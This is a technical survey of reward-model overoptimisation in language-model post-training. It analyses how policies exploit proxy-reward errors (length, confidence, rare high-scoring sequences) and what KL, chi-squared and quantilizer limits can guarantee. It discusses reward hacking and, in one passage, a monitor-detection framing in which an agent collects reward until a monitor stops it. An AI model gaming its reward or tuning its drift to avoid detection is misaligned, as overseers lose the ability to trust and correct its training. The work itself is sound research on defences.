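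In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with a non-zero penalty, β = 0.02. They used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. How strong this penalty is depends on the scale of the reward. If the proxy reward were normal with standard deviation 1, the exact optimum at β = 0.02 would lie 1,250 nats from the base policy. Over a response of about 200 tokens, that is 6 nats per token, as if nearly every token were one that the base policy picks once in 450 times. A useful assistant is unlikely to be close to such a policy.

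For a normal proxy with standard deviation s, inverting the same formula shows that the tilted policy reaches a given KL at β = s/√(2·KL). The best-of-n experiments, which end at 8 and 10 nats, correspond to β of about 0.25s and 0.22s. The published curves therefore cover moderate optimisation and provide little evidence about how an exact optimum would behave at a tenth of those β values. A run's measured KL is a better guide than its β to its position on such a curve.

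### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model built on Pythia 1.4B, have the heavy tails that their unfavourable theorems assume. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and then 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated.

One of their tools was the Hill estimator. Sort the scores from the highest, x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ …, choose a number k, and compute

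H(k) = (1/k)·[log(x_1/x_(k+1)) + … + log(x_k/x_(k+1))].

If P(U > x) falls like x^−a, H(k) settles near 1/a over a range of k. If the tails are light, H(k) keeps decreasing as k shrinks and the estimate uses only more extreme scores.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text, with a longer tail on the low side. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimator was about 0.20 at the high end but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues interpreted this as consistent with light tails.

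A stable value of 0.20 would in fact indicate a power law with exponent 5, which is heavy-tailed. But a single value near 0.20 is weak evidence either way. For a standard normal distribution, H is about 0.21 for the top 5 per cent of scores, 0.13 for the top 1 per cent and 0.08 for the top 0.1 per cent. The estimator also depends on where the scale has its zero, which for a reward model is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every score would cut the first of those figures from 0.21 to about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the text from Llama, which is reasonable, since nobody uses random tokens as a base policy. (Whether any sample can certify a tail is a further question.)

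Random sampling gives little information about the extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran the gradient-guided search described earlier. Its best sequence had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340. The crossover between this sequence and ordinary text depends slightly on the sign of the mean base reward, which they print as 0.3329, but the gain they report fits only −0.3329.

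For this sequence to hold half of the tilted policy's probability, its weight must match the combined weight of all other responses. By convexity, that combined weight is at least about exp(−0.333/β), because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. So

2.238/β − 1,339.7 ≥ −0.333/β, which gives β ≤ 2.571/1,339.7 ≈ 0.0019.

With the printed sign, the threshold would be 0.0014. Both thresholds are upper limits, because ordinary text with high scores would add to the weight competing with the sequence. At β = 0.02, on this reward model's scale, the odds of the sequence against everything else are below e^−1,211.

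This is reassuring about one string of tokens, but the crossover formula implies that a penalised policy should be tested for the reward a response gains per nat of improbability, not for the highest reward alone. A fluent exploit with a reward of only 2 and a log-probability of −100 could take over at a β of up to about 0.023, ten times higher than for that string. A search could look for such responses by maximising the reward gained per nat.

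More recently, Aouad and colleagues plotted a gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions are skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, and the most skewed one also has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Like Kwa and colleagues' result for Llama's text, this suggests that the long tail of a reward tends to be on the low side. The theorems concern the tail of the error, which neither study measures. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy makes a light-tailed error likely, since two heavy tails would otherwise have to cancel.

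### Why the true reward turns down

If the error were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the repaired Theorem 4 would rule out any downturn in true reward for the tilted policy. But the experiments show a downturn for best-of-n and PPO. Gao and colleagues rule out independent normal errors as the whole explanation, because the expected true reward would then always rise with the proxy score. They favour the explanation that the reward model fails outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helped.

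Kwa and colleagues' explanation, dependence between error and true reward, is more general and includes this case. It needs to be more precise, because dependence can also be harmless. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the proxy is the average true reward given the data. It underrates the best responses and overrates the worst, so its error is negatively correlated with the true reward, yet selection never hurts. Best-of-n does harm when, above some proxy score, higher-scoring responses have a lower average true reward.

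The main rival explanation is that the errors have heavier tails than Kwa and colleagues detected. For best-of-n, another possibility is that the errors are independent of the true reward and light-tailed, but the logarithm of their density is not concave. If it were concave, as it is for normal, uniform and exponential errors, then under independence a higher proxy score would never lower the expected true reward, and neither would a larger n.

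Suppose that the true reward V is standard normal and that the proxy's error X is bounded and independent of V, equal to 0 for 999 responses in 1,000 and 6 for the remaining one. The mean true reward of best-of-n rises to about 2.3 near n = 100, when the sample rarely includes an overrated response. It falls to about 0.9 near n = 3,000, when the sample usually includes a few overrated responses and best-of-n picks one of them. The decline is temporary, and by n = 100,000 the mean has risen to 2.5, because the sample then includes about a hundred overrated responses and best-of-n picks the one with the highest true reward.

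Two observations would distinguish between these explanations. Under independence, a higher true reward always improves a response's chance of winning, so best-of-n cannot push the mean true reward below the base policy's. A fall below that level would therefore prove dependence, regardless of how heavy the tails are. For an exact tilted policy, dependence and heavy tails would be the only possible explanations for any downturn. The explanations can also be tested more directly, because both sets of experiments record a gold score and a proxy score for the same responses. Subtracting the gold score, V, from the proxy score gives X for each response, and these pairs are a sample from the joint distribution of V and X.

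Dependence seems the most likely explanation, mainly because reward models have known faults that could produce it, such as a preference for length and confidence. The curves alone do not establish this. They also omit the error that arises when human labels differ from what people really want, because a gold reward model cannot detect it.

### Fixes that move the error elsewhere

If the errors depend on features such as length, one remedy is to stop rewarding those features. Lamparth and colleagues tested this in the GRPO runs mentioned above by subtracting λ/100 per token from the reward, with four random seeds for each λ of 0, 4 and 8.

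| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which optimisation moves from the penalised feature to another that the reward model also overrates. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

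The penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points while confidence rose by 4, but the experiment does not show that the rise in confidence caused the drop in accuracy. Shorter answers may be less accurate for simpler reasons, such as leaving less room to work out the answer.

The lengths also show how far these runs were from their exact optima. For the tilted policy, raising λ shortens the mean response at a rate of Var(length)/(100β), where Var(length) is the variance among responses to the same prompt. At β = 0.02, a total fall of 34 tokens would imply a standard deviation of about 3 tokens among responses some 200 tokens long. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, which can act like a larger β, but even a tenfold larger β would imply only about 9 tokens. Responses to one prompt surely vary more than that, so the harm appeared even though training almost certainly stopped well short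 of the optimum.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also reports that a length correction changes the trade-off between KL and win rate but does not eliminate overoptimisation, and may make it worse. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that removes the correlation between reward and length. Across a benchmark, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models ended up scoring shorter answers higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so it is affected by the correlation within a prompt.

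They also prove that a tester cannot detect such failures from scores on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed and varies only the base policy. The correction succeeds with one base policy, succeeds but strengthens a different bias with another, and lowers the true reward with two others. The test scores are identical in all four cases because the test data do not depend on the base policy, although the tilted policy does.

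Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigation studies and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two base policies, by best-of-n or a short training run, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses.

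## What can be guaranteed at a fixed distance from the base policy?

A guarantee, unlike a fitted curve, has to cover every policy within a fixed distance of the base policy, including ones nobody has trained. Such guarantees exist and have short proofs. Each combines a measure of distance with an assumption about the proxy reward's error under the base policy, and a weaker assumption requires a stricter measure of distance.

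### How far an average can move

The proof for KL starts from the inequality behind Theorem 2, known as a variational formula. With β = 1, it becomes, for every function h of the response with finite E0[exp(h)],

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E0[exp(h)].

Mroueh applies the formula to a quantity W that is sub-Gaussian with constant σ.

1. Set h = λ(W − E0[W]) for some λ > 0. Sub-Gaussian tails make the last term at most λ²σ²/2.
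2. Divide by λ. The mean of W rises by at most KL/λ + λσ²/2.
3. Choose the λ that makes this smallest, √(2·KL)/σ.

Applying the same steps to −W limits the fall, so

|E_π[W] − E0[W]| ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π0)).

Statisticians call this a transportation inequality. The mean can move by at most σ when the policy is half a nat from the base policy, and by at most 4.47σ when it is 10 nats away.

### A certificate for the true reward

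When W is the proxy reward, the inequality is the ceiling on proxy gain from the first section. It is more useful when W is the error X. The true gain (the rise in mean true reward over the base policy) is the proxy gain minus the rise in mean error, so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ_X·√(2·KL),

where σ_X is the sub-Gaussian constant of the error. This lower limit is a certificate. It holds for any policy, whether it comes from PPO, best-of-n or a half-finished run, and it does not require V and X to be independent.

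Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1, and the tilted policy is 10 nats from the base policy. The proxy reward has standard deviation √2, so it rises by √2·√20 = 6.32. The error can account for at most 4.47 of this, so the true reward must rise by at least 1.85. It actually rises by 3.16, because the policy raises V and X equally.

The KL, the proxy gain and σ_X alone cannot guarantee a true gain above 1.85. If the error were a multiple of the proxy, X = U/√2, it would still have standard deviation 1, and the true gain would be exactly 1.85.

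In a harmful case, V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. The proxy again has variance 2 and rises by 6.32 at 10 nats. The covariance of U and V is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the true reward falls by 1.58. The certificate is 6.32 − 2·4.47 = −2.62, which is negative, so it correctly does not guarantee an improvement.

Mroueh also covers slightly heavier tails, which add a parameter c and change the limit to σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL. For exponential error with mean 1, σ and c are both 1, so the limit at 10 nats is 14.5, while the largest possible rise is 12.6. For heavy-tailed error, no function of the KL can serve as a limit, because the construction behind Theorem 1 achieves any gain at almost no KL.

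Mroueh's own results on proxy and true reward mostly point in the other direction. One of them assumes that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than ε, and shows that the true gain of best-of-n is at most

σ·√(2·[log n − (n − 1)/n]) + 2ε·T,

where T is a limit on the total variation distance between best-of-n and the base policy. A policy that loses 100 units of true reward satisfies this inequality. A second result, for the tilted policy, subtracts a term for the proxy's overestimation, but it is an upper limit too. These results can explain why true reward disappoints, but they do not protect it. Mroueh does remark that best-of-n has a lower limit as well if the reward's upper tail is heavy enough, minus the same 2ε·T. That version protects true reward only if the error is small on every response, including those that the base policy almost never gives.

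### A penalty or a budget

The certificate depends on the KL. A developer who sets a KL budget knows this number before training, while a developer who sets a penalty learns it afterwards. The penalty has a guarantee of its own, however. Setting λ = 1/β in step 2 gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − β·KL) − σ_X²/(2β).

The bracket is the improvement in the training objective. KL-penalised training therefore raises a lower bound on true reward, and the bound becomes positive once the objective has improved by more than σ_X²/(2β). In the independent normal example, the tilted policy at 10 nats has β = 0.316, its objective has improved by 3.16, and the guaranteed true gain is 1.58. This is a little below 1.85 because setting 1/λ = β does not give the tightest bound.

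Noise in the proxy affects penalties and budgets differently. When V and X are independent, the tilted policy at a fixed β has the same mean true reward whatever the error, as the repair of Theorem 4 showed. But raising the error adds to the KL, which under a budget leaves less KL for raising the true reward. With normal variables of standard deviation 1, a budget of 10 nats gives a true gain of 3.16 with the noisy proxy and 4.47 with a perfect one.

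A long error tail makes the difference much larger. Let V be standard normal and let the error X be independent of it, with P(X > x) falling like x^−3 from x = 1 and X never exceeding 100. With a budget of 1 nat, the best policy for the proxy has β of about 7.8 and gains only 0.13 in true reward, against 1.41 with a perfect reward. More than 99 per cent of the budget goes to increasing the error, because a policy that produces errors close to 100 about one time in ten raises the mean proxy reward by nearly 9.

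A penalty with β = 0.71 would recover the whole 1.41 despite the noise. The resulting policy would be almost 18 nats from the base policy, and nearly all its responses would have errors close to 100, which are harmless under exact independence.

If the errors might depend on the true reward, a budget has the advantage of limiting the loss however bad the proxy is. Applying the transportation inequality to the true reward V shows that it can fall by at most σ_V·√(2·KL). A budget of half a nat therefore limits the loss to one σ_V.

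According to Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), developers usually choose β by hand or by grid search, and implementations that adjust β to reach a KL target still need someone to choose the target. Their paper, *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, proposes a rule based on detection. A monitor reads a model's responses one by one and tests whether they come from the base policy. With a false-alarm rate of α, it needs about log(1/α)/KL responses to detect a change. An agent that collects reward until the monitor stops it should therefore maximise reward per nat of KL, and the policy that does so is a tilted policy at one particular β.

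The rule needs the base policy's mean reward to be negative. The developer can ensure this by subtracting c, the smallest improvement that would make training worthwhile, from the reward. For a normal proxy with base mean 0 and standard deviation s before the subtraction, the rule gives β = s²/(2c) and a KL of 2c²/s², which is 2 nats when c = s. The developer therefore chooses c instead of β. The rule uses only the proxy reward, so it does not limit how much true reward can be lost.

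### Chi-squared divergence

The certificate has a weakness that does not show up in the normal examples, which is that an error's sub-Gaussian constant can be much larger than its standard deviation. In the earlier exploit example, the error is 12 on a response with base probability e^−30 and zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation is 0.0000037, but its sub-Gaussian constant is 12/√60, or about 1.55. The constant has to be this large because a policy 4.6 nats from the base policy could give the exploit 17 per cent of the time.

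Chi-squared divergence avoids the problem. Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the probability ratio, which averages 1 under the base policy. Then

E_π[X] − E0[X] = E0[(w − 1)·(X − E0[X])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of w times that of X. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence, χ², so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − sd(X)·√χ².

The error needs a finite variance and nothing more. The table compares the two certificates for exact tilted policies.

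| Example | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | KL certificate | Chi-squared certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normals, β = 1.41 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Independent normals, β = 0.316 | 10 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 1.85 | −22,020 |
| Exploit, β = 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.7 | 0.99 |
| Exploit, β = 0.05 | 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −3.8 | 0.94 |
| Exploit, β = 0.04 | 14.2 | 1.39 | −3.44 | −6.9 | −3.44 |

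Neither certificate is always better. For normal variables χ² is exp(2·KL) − 1, which is about 485 million at 10 nats, so the second certificate is vacuous there. In the exploit example it is almost exact on both sides of the crossover, while the KL certificate fails even where the policy is nearly perfect. (A developer would need to know the tiny standard deviation, and a sample that contains no exploits would put it at zero.)

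Chi-squared divergence also becomes large for the policies in Theorem 1 whose KL goes to zero, provided the proxy reward has finite variance. When the tail falls like t^−3, the construction with c = 1 gives probability 1/t to responses with base probability t^−3. These responses contribute (1/t)²/t^−3 = t to χ². At t = 100 the KL is 0.08 and χ² is about 100. At t = 1,000,000 the KL is 0.00003 and χ² is about a million. The mean proxy reward rises by about 1.5 in both cases, so as t grows, a chi-squared penalty on these policies increases while a KL penalty shrinks. With a tail of t^−a, the same calculation gives t^(a−2), which goes to zero when a is below 2 and the variance is infinite.

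A penalty on χ² also leads to a different optimal policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the maximiser of E_π[U] − (β/2)·χ² as

π(y) = π0(y)·max{0, (U(y) − ν)/β},

with ν chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The reward enters linearly, where the KL penalty has an exponential. If β is at least the gap between the mean and the minimum of U under the base policy, no response has its probability cut below zero by the formula, and w = 1 + (U − E0[U])/β. The true gain is then exactly Cov(U, V)/β, with the covariance taken under the base policy. A positive covariance under the base policy is therefore enough for an improvement over this range of β, whatever the distribution of the error. For the KL penalty it was not enough, as the noisy-band examples showed.

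In the exploit example, this range extends down to β = 0.01, where the chi-squared optimum almost always gives the good response and gives the exploit about twice in 10^11 responses. The exploit reaches a probability of one half only when β falls to about 2 × 10^−13. With a KL penalty, it overtakes the good response at β = 0.039. The β values of the two penalties are not comparable, but the effects of the exploit's rarity are. Halving the exploit's base probability halves the β at which it overtakes the good response under a chi-squared penalty, but hardly changes that β under a KL penalty.

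### A guarantee from correlation

Rewards often come in arbitrary units, which makes the difference U − V hard to interpret. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and assume that it is positive. Let g be the proxy gain divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Their theorem is

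true gain / sd(V) ≥ (1/r)·[g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

To prove the theorem, let u and v be the two rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then u − r·v has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its mean under π is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the result. The theorem's bound increases with r despite the factor 1/r, because g can never exceed √χ².

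The limit is positive when g² > (1 − r²)·χ². With r = 0.7, the squared proxy gain has to be more than 51 per cent of χ². A small change improves the size of the guarantee. Split v into r·u and a remainder that is uncorrelated with u under the base policy. The squares of the movements along u and along the scaled remainder add up to at most χ², which gives

true gain / sd(V) ≥ r·g − √((1 − r²)·(χ² − g²)).

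This limit is positive under the same condition. With r = 0.7, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, it guarantees a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 from the original theorem.

Laidlaw and colleagues state their theorem for agents that act over many steps. They replace the distribution of responses with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state. The two are equivalent for a chatbot giving one response, but they differ for longer tasks because small changes in behaviour can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

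The experiments tested the penalties in five environments, each with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. With no penalty, the trained cars block a motorway slip road so that traffic on the motorway flows freely. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, at the best penalty strength for each method.

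| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

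Every unpenalised run ended far below its base policy, and every chi-squared run in the table ended above it. Much of the improvement comes from using occupancy measures. For glucose, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared. The choice of divergence mattered more in the gridworld, where the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. For RLHF, the setting closest to this report's other experiments, chi-squared was ahead by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

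The experiments support the form of the penalty more than they support the guarantee. The theorem's recommended strength for the penalty on √χ² is sd(U)·√(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues instead searched a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe. However, they found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would make it safer to choose a strength without observing the true reward.

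### A cap on probability ratios

If the error has a finite mean but perhaps no finite variance, a developer can cap the ratio π/π0 itself, as Jessica Taylor's quantilizers do. A quantilizer with parameter q ranks the base policy's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) motivates the idea with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it might accidentally cause a crash.

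No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative,

E_π[cost] ≤ E0[cost]/q.

If the base policy causes a crash once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound depends only on q and the base policy's crash rate, so it holds even if the proxy favours the actions most likely to cause a crash. Among all policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, the quantilizer has the highest mean proxy reward. Its protection depends on the base policy being safe. If the base policy causes a crash once in a hundred runs, the bound for q = 0.01 allows a crash on every run.

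Selecting a top fraction q is the same as selecting by a threshold on U, so Theorems 5 and 6 apply to quantilizers as q goes to 0. The cost inequality holds at every q and does not assume independence.

If the ratio is at most M, the KL is at most log M and χ² is at most M − 1, so one can compare the guarantees at the same cap. The last column gives the largest mean error each method allows when M = 100 and the error is standard normal.

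| Quantity used | Assumption on the error | Limit on the mean error | Standard normal, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ≤ log M | sub-Gaussian, mean 0 | σ_X·√(2·log M) | 3.03 |
| χ² ≤ M − 1 | finite variance, mean 0 | sd(X)·√(M − 1) | 9.95 |
| Ratio ≤ M | finite mean | M·E0[max(X, 0)] | 39.9 |

The exact worst case is the average error over the worst hundredth of base responses, which is 2.67 here. The same kind of average gives the exact worst case for any M, but computing it requires knowing the whole distribution of the error. The table shows how much weaker the guarantee becomes when less is known about that distribution.

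### Best-of-n with an imperfect proxy

Best-of-n satisfies such a cap automatically, because it makes no response more than n times as likely as under the base policy. Mroueh shows, under the same mild conditions as for the KL, that its χ² divergence from the base policy is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about n/2. For the independent normals with n = 100, the proxy gain is 3.55 and the true gain is 1.77. The KL certificate guarantees a true gain of at least 0.86, while the χ² certificate gives a vacuous lower bound of −3.5.

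Two papers from 2025 instead bound the regret, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of some comparison policy π* in mean true reward. Huang and colleagues let both rewards lie between 0 and R and measure the error by ε = √E0[X²]. Their measure of coverage, C, is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the base policy. For large enough n, the regret is at most of order

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n.

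The first term falls with n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term grows with n, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a rare response that the proxy overrates. The best n balances the two terms and gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), ignoring R, C and logarithmic factors.

Huang and colleagues show that both features are unavoidable for best-of-n. For each n above a constant, there are problems with good coverage where the regret is about ε·√n, and no choice of n improves on ε^(2/3) in the worst case. The best guarantee possible for any method is of order ε·√C. If ε is 0.001, then ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger than ε.

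All these statements contain unspecified constants, so they do not give a number for a particular n. A short argument gives one under a stronger assumption about coverage, that π* never gives a response more than M times the probability that the base policy gives it.

1. From n base draws, rejection sampling (accepting each draw y with probability π*(y)/(M·π0(y))) yields a draw from π* with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/M).
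2. Best-of-n picks the draw with the highest proxy reward, so its mean proxy reward is below that of π* by at most R·exp(−n/M).
3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the mean size of the error is at most ε·√M under π* and at most ε·n/√(2n − 1) under best-of-n.

Adding these up gives

regret ≤ R·exp(−n/M) + ε·√M + ε·n/√(2n − 1).

With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and M = 10, the regret is at most 0.089 at n = 50. The bound then rises with n, reaching 0.74 at n = 10,000 and becoming vacuous at about n = 19,000. Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on n and ε, but with an unspecified constant.

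Aminian and colleagues obtain a regret bound for best-of-n that does not grow with n. Let C_U be one over the base probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and define C_V in the same way for the true reward. The regret against the best possible policy is at most

max|X|·(√C_U + √C_V) + 2R·√(½·log(1 + (C_U − 1)/n)).

Because C_U and C_V are both at least 1, the factors √C_U and √C_V can only weaken the first term, which is at least 2·max|X|. This is no better than a simple limit that always holds. The response with the highest proxy reward is at most 2·max|X| worse than the best response, because the proxy can underrate the best response by at most max|X| and overrate the chosen one by at most the same amount. The whole bound can still be informative when max|X| is small. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as above improves the first term by allowing ε in place of max|X|.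 With ε = 0.01 and C_U = C_V = 100, the first term becomes 0.2. The second term is still small only when n is well above C_U.

Aminian and colleagues also analyse soft best-of-n, which chooses among the draws with weights exp(U/β). Its regret bound has a smaller error term than the bound for best-of-n, but an additional term, β·log C_V. They identify conditions under which the soft best-of-n bound is lower, but a lower upper bound doesn't establish that the method has less regret.

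Huang and colleagues reach the optimal order, ε·√C, by replacing best-of-n with a method that samples from the chi-squared optimum. The method draws n responses to estimate ν, then draws again and accepts each response with probability proportional to max{0, (U − ν)/β}. For any β, the regret is at most of order

ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β,

provided that n is at least of order R/β, up to a logarithm. Additional draws do not weaken this guarantee, since β now controls the distance from the base policy and n only controls how accurately the method samples. According to Huang and colleagues, the KL-tilted policy can fail to reach the same guarantee at every β.

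On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n with a weak reward model rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not decline. The theoretical choice of β is ε/√C, which requires knowing ε, the size of the error under the base policy, and C, which measures how well the base policy covers good responses.

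## What must be added when the reward is learned from finite data?

The guarantees at a fixed distance take the size of the proxy's error as an input. A developer who fits a reward model to human comparisons has to infer that size from the amount of data and assumptions about the true reward. Training adds further losses because the optimiser works with a limited set of prompts and responses and stops before reaching an optimum.

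### Four sources of loss

Write J_V(π) = E_π[V] − β·KL(π‖π0) for the penalised objective with the true reward, and J_U for the same objective with the learned reward U. Let π_V and π_U be the tilted policies that maximise them, and let π̂ be the policy that training returns. Since V = U − X, the trained policy's shortfall on the true objective is

J_V(π_V) − J_V(π̂) = (E_π̂[X] − E_{π_V}[X]) + (J_U(π_V) − J_U(π̂)).

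The first bracket measures how much more the reward model overestimates the trained policy's reward than the ideal policy's. The second is at most J_U(π_U) − J_U(π̂), the gap between the best achievable value of the training objective and the value the trained policy reaches.

Let U∞ be the reward that the same fitting method would produce from unlimited comparisons. The error X is then (U − U∞) + (U∞ − V). More comparisons shrink the estimation error, U − U∞, but not the misspecification, U∞ − V, which arises when no reward model of the chosen form matches V or when raters consistently prefer something other than what the developers want.

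Training maximises an average Ĵ_U over sampled prompts and responses, so its shortfall also splits:

J_U(π_U) − J_U(π̂) = [J_U(π_U) − Ĵ_U(π_U)] + [Ĵ_U(π_U) − Ĵ_U(π̂)] + [Ĵ_U(π̂) − J_U(π̂)].

The outer terms are sampling errors, which shrink with more prompts and responses. The middle term is optimisation error, which depends on how long and how well the optimiser runs.

Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(V(b) − V(a))), which depends only on the difference in reward. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore changes neither the preference probabilities nor the tilted policy, so an error bound needs to hold only after subtracting the best constant for each prompt.

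### What an error costs on the penalised objective

Suppose that the optimiser is exact, so that π̂ = π_U. By the identity in the first section, a policy falls short of the best penalised objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. Applied to J_V, this means that optimising U in place of V costs exactly

J_V(π_V) − J_V(π_U) = β·KL(π_U‖π_V).

If the error is at most ε in size on every response, this cost is at most ε²/(2β).

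1. Since U = V + X, π_U is proportional to π_V·exp(X/β). Tilting by the error alone leads from one policy to the other.
2. Let π_t be proportional to π_V·exp(tX), so that t runs from 0 to 1/β. By the formulas for tilted policies in the first section, KL(π_t‖π_V) grows at the rate t·Var(X), with the variance taken under π_t.
3. A quantity between −ε and ε has variance at most ε². Adding up t·ε² from 0 to 1/β gives a KL of at most ε²/(2β²), and multiplying by β gives the bound.

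A cruder argument gives a bound of 2ε. When π̂ = π_U, the second bracket in the first formula is never positive, and the first is at most 2ε because both of its averages lie between −ε and ε.

For ε = 0.1 the two bounds are as follows.

| β | ε²/(2β) | 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The quadratic bound is tighter than the 2ε bound only when β is above ε/4. Below that, the worst-case loss is close to 2ε. For example, suppose that β = ε/10 and that the model overestimates the reward of one response by ε and underestimates all other rewards by ε. If π_V gives that response with probability 4 × 10⁻⁸, the loss is about 1.6ε.

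This threshold determines how quickly more data reduce the loss. Estimation error usually shrinks like c/√n, where n is the number of observations and c is a constant. At a fixed β, the loss eventually falls like c²/(2βn), which statisticians call a fast rate. If β goes to 0 at a fixed n, only the bound 2c/√n remains. The fast rate applies once n exceeds c²/(16β²), which for c = 10 is 625 observations at β = 0.1 and 62,500 at β = 0.01.

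### The objective includes the penalty

A small loss on J_V does not mean a high true reward. If β is very large, π_U and π_V both stay near the base policy, so the loss is tiny even if both have low true reward. The loss can also be positive when π_U has a higher true reward than π_V. Suppose V is standard normal under the base policy, β = 1, and the reward model doubles every reward, so U = 2V. Then the mean true reward is 2 under π_U and 1 under π_V. But π_U is 2 nats from the base policy and π_V is only 0.5 nats from it, so π_U scores 0 on the penalised objective and π_V scores 0.5.

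To bound the true reward itself, one has to add the penalty back. For any comparison policy π*,

E_{π*}[V] − E_{π_U}[V] ≤ min{ε²/(2β), 2ε} + β·KL(π*‖π0).

If π* is k nats from the base policy, the best choice of β reduces the right-hand side to ε·√(2k) or 2ε, whichever is smaller. The quadratic bound therefore improves the guarantee on true reward only when π* is within 2 nats of the base policy. At 10 nats, the quadratic bound gives about 4.5ε, so the developer would do better to drop the penalty and choose the highest-scoring response, which loses at most 2ε.

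This conclusion requires the error to be small on every response. Human comparisons usually limit the error only on average, over responses like those raters saw.

### Why a KL penalty is not enough with a fixed dataset

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study offline alignment, where the developer has n comparisons between responses from the base policy and can't collect more. They conclude that overoptimisation in this setting comes mostly from poor use of the available information rather than from missing information, because the data support a much better guarantee than the usual methods achieve.

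The guarantee depends on coverage, measured as in the previous section by C_π, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π from the base policy. A method is fragile if it needs data in proportion to the largest C_π of any policy it might choose, because some policy nearly always favours responses that are rare in the data. With single-policy coverage, the data requirement depends only on the C_π of the policy one hopes to match. Huang and colleagues treat this as the standard for robustness to overoptimisation. It also protects the base policy's performance, since C_π is 1 for the base policy.

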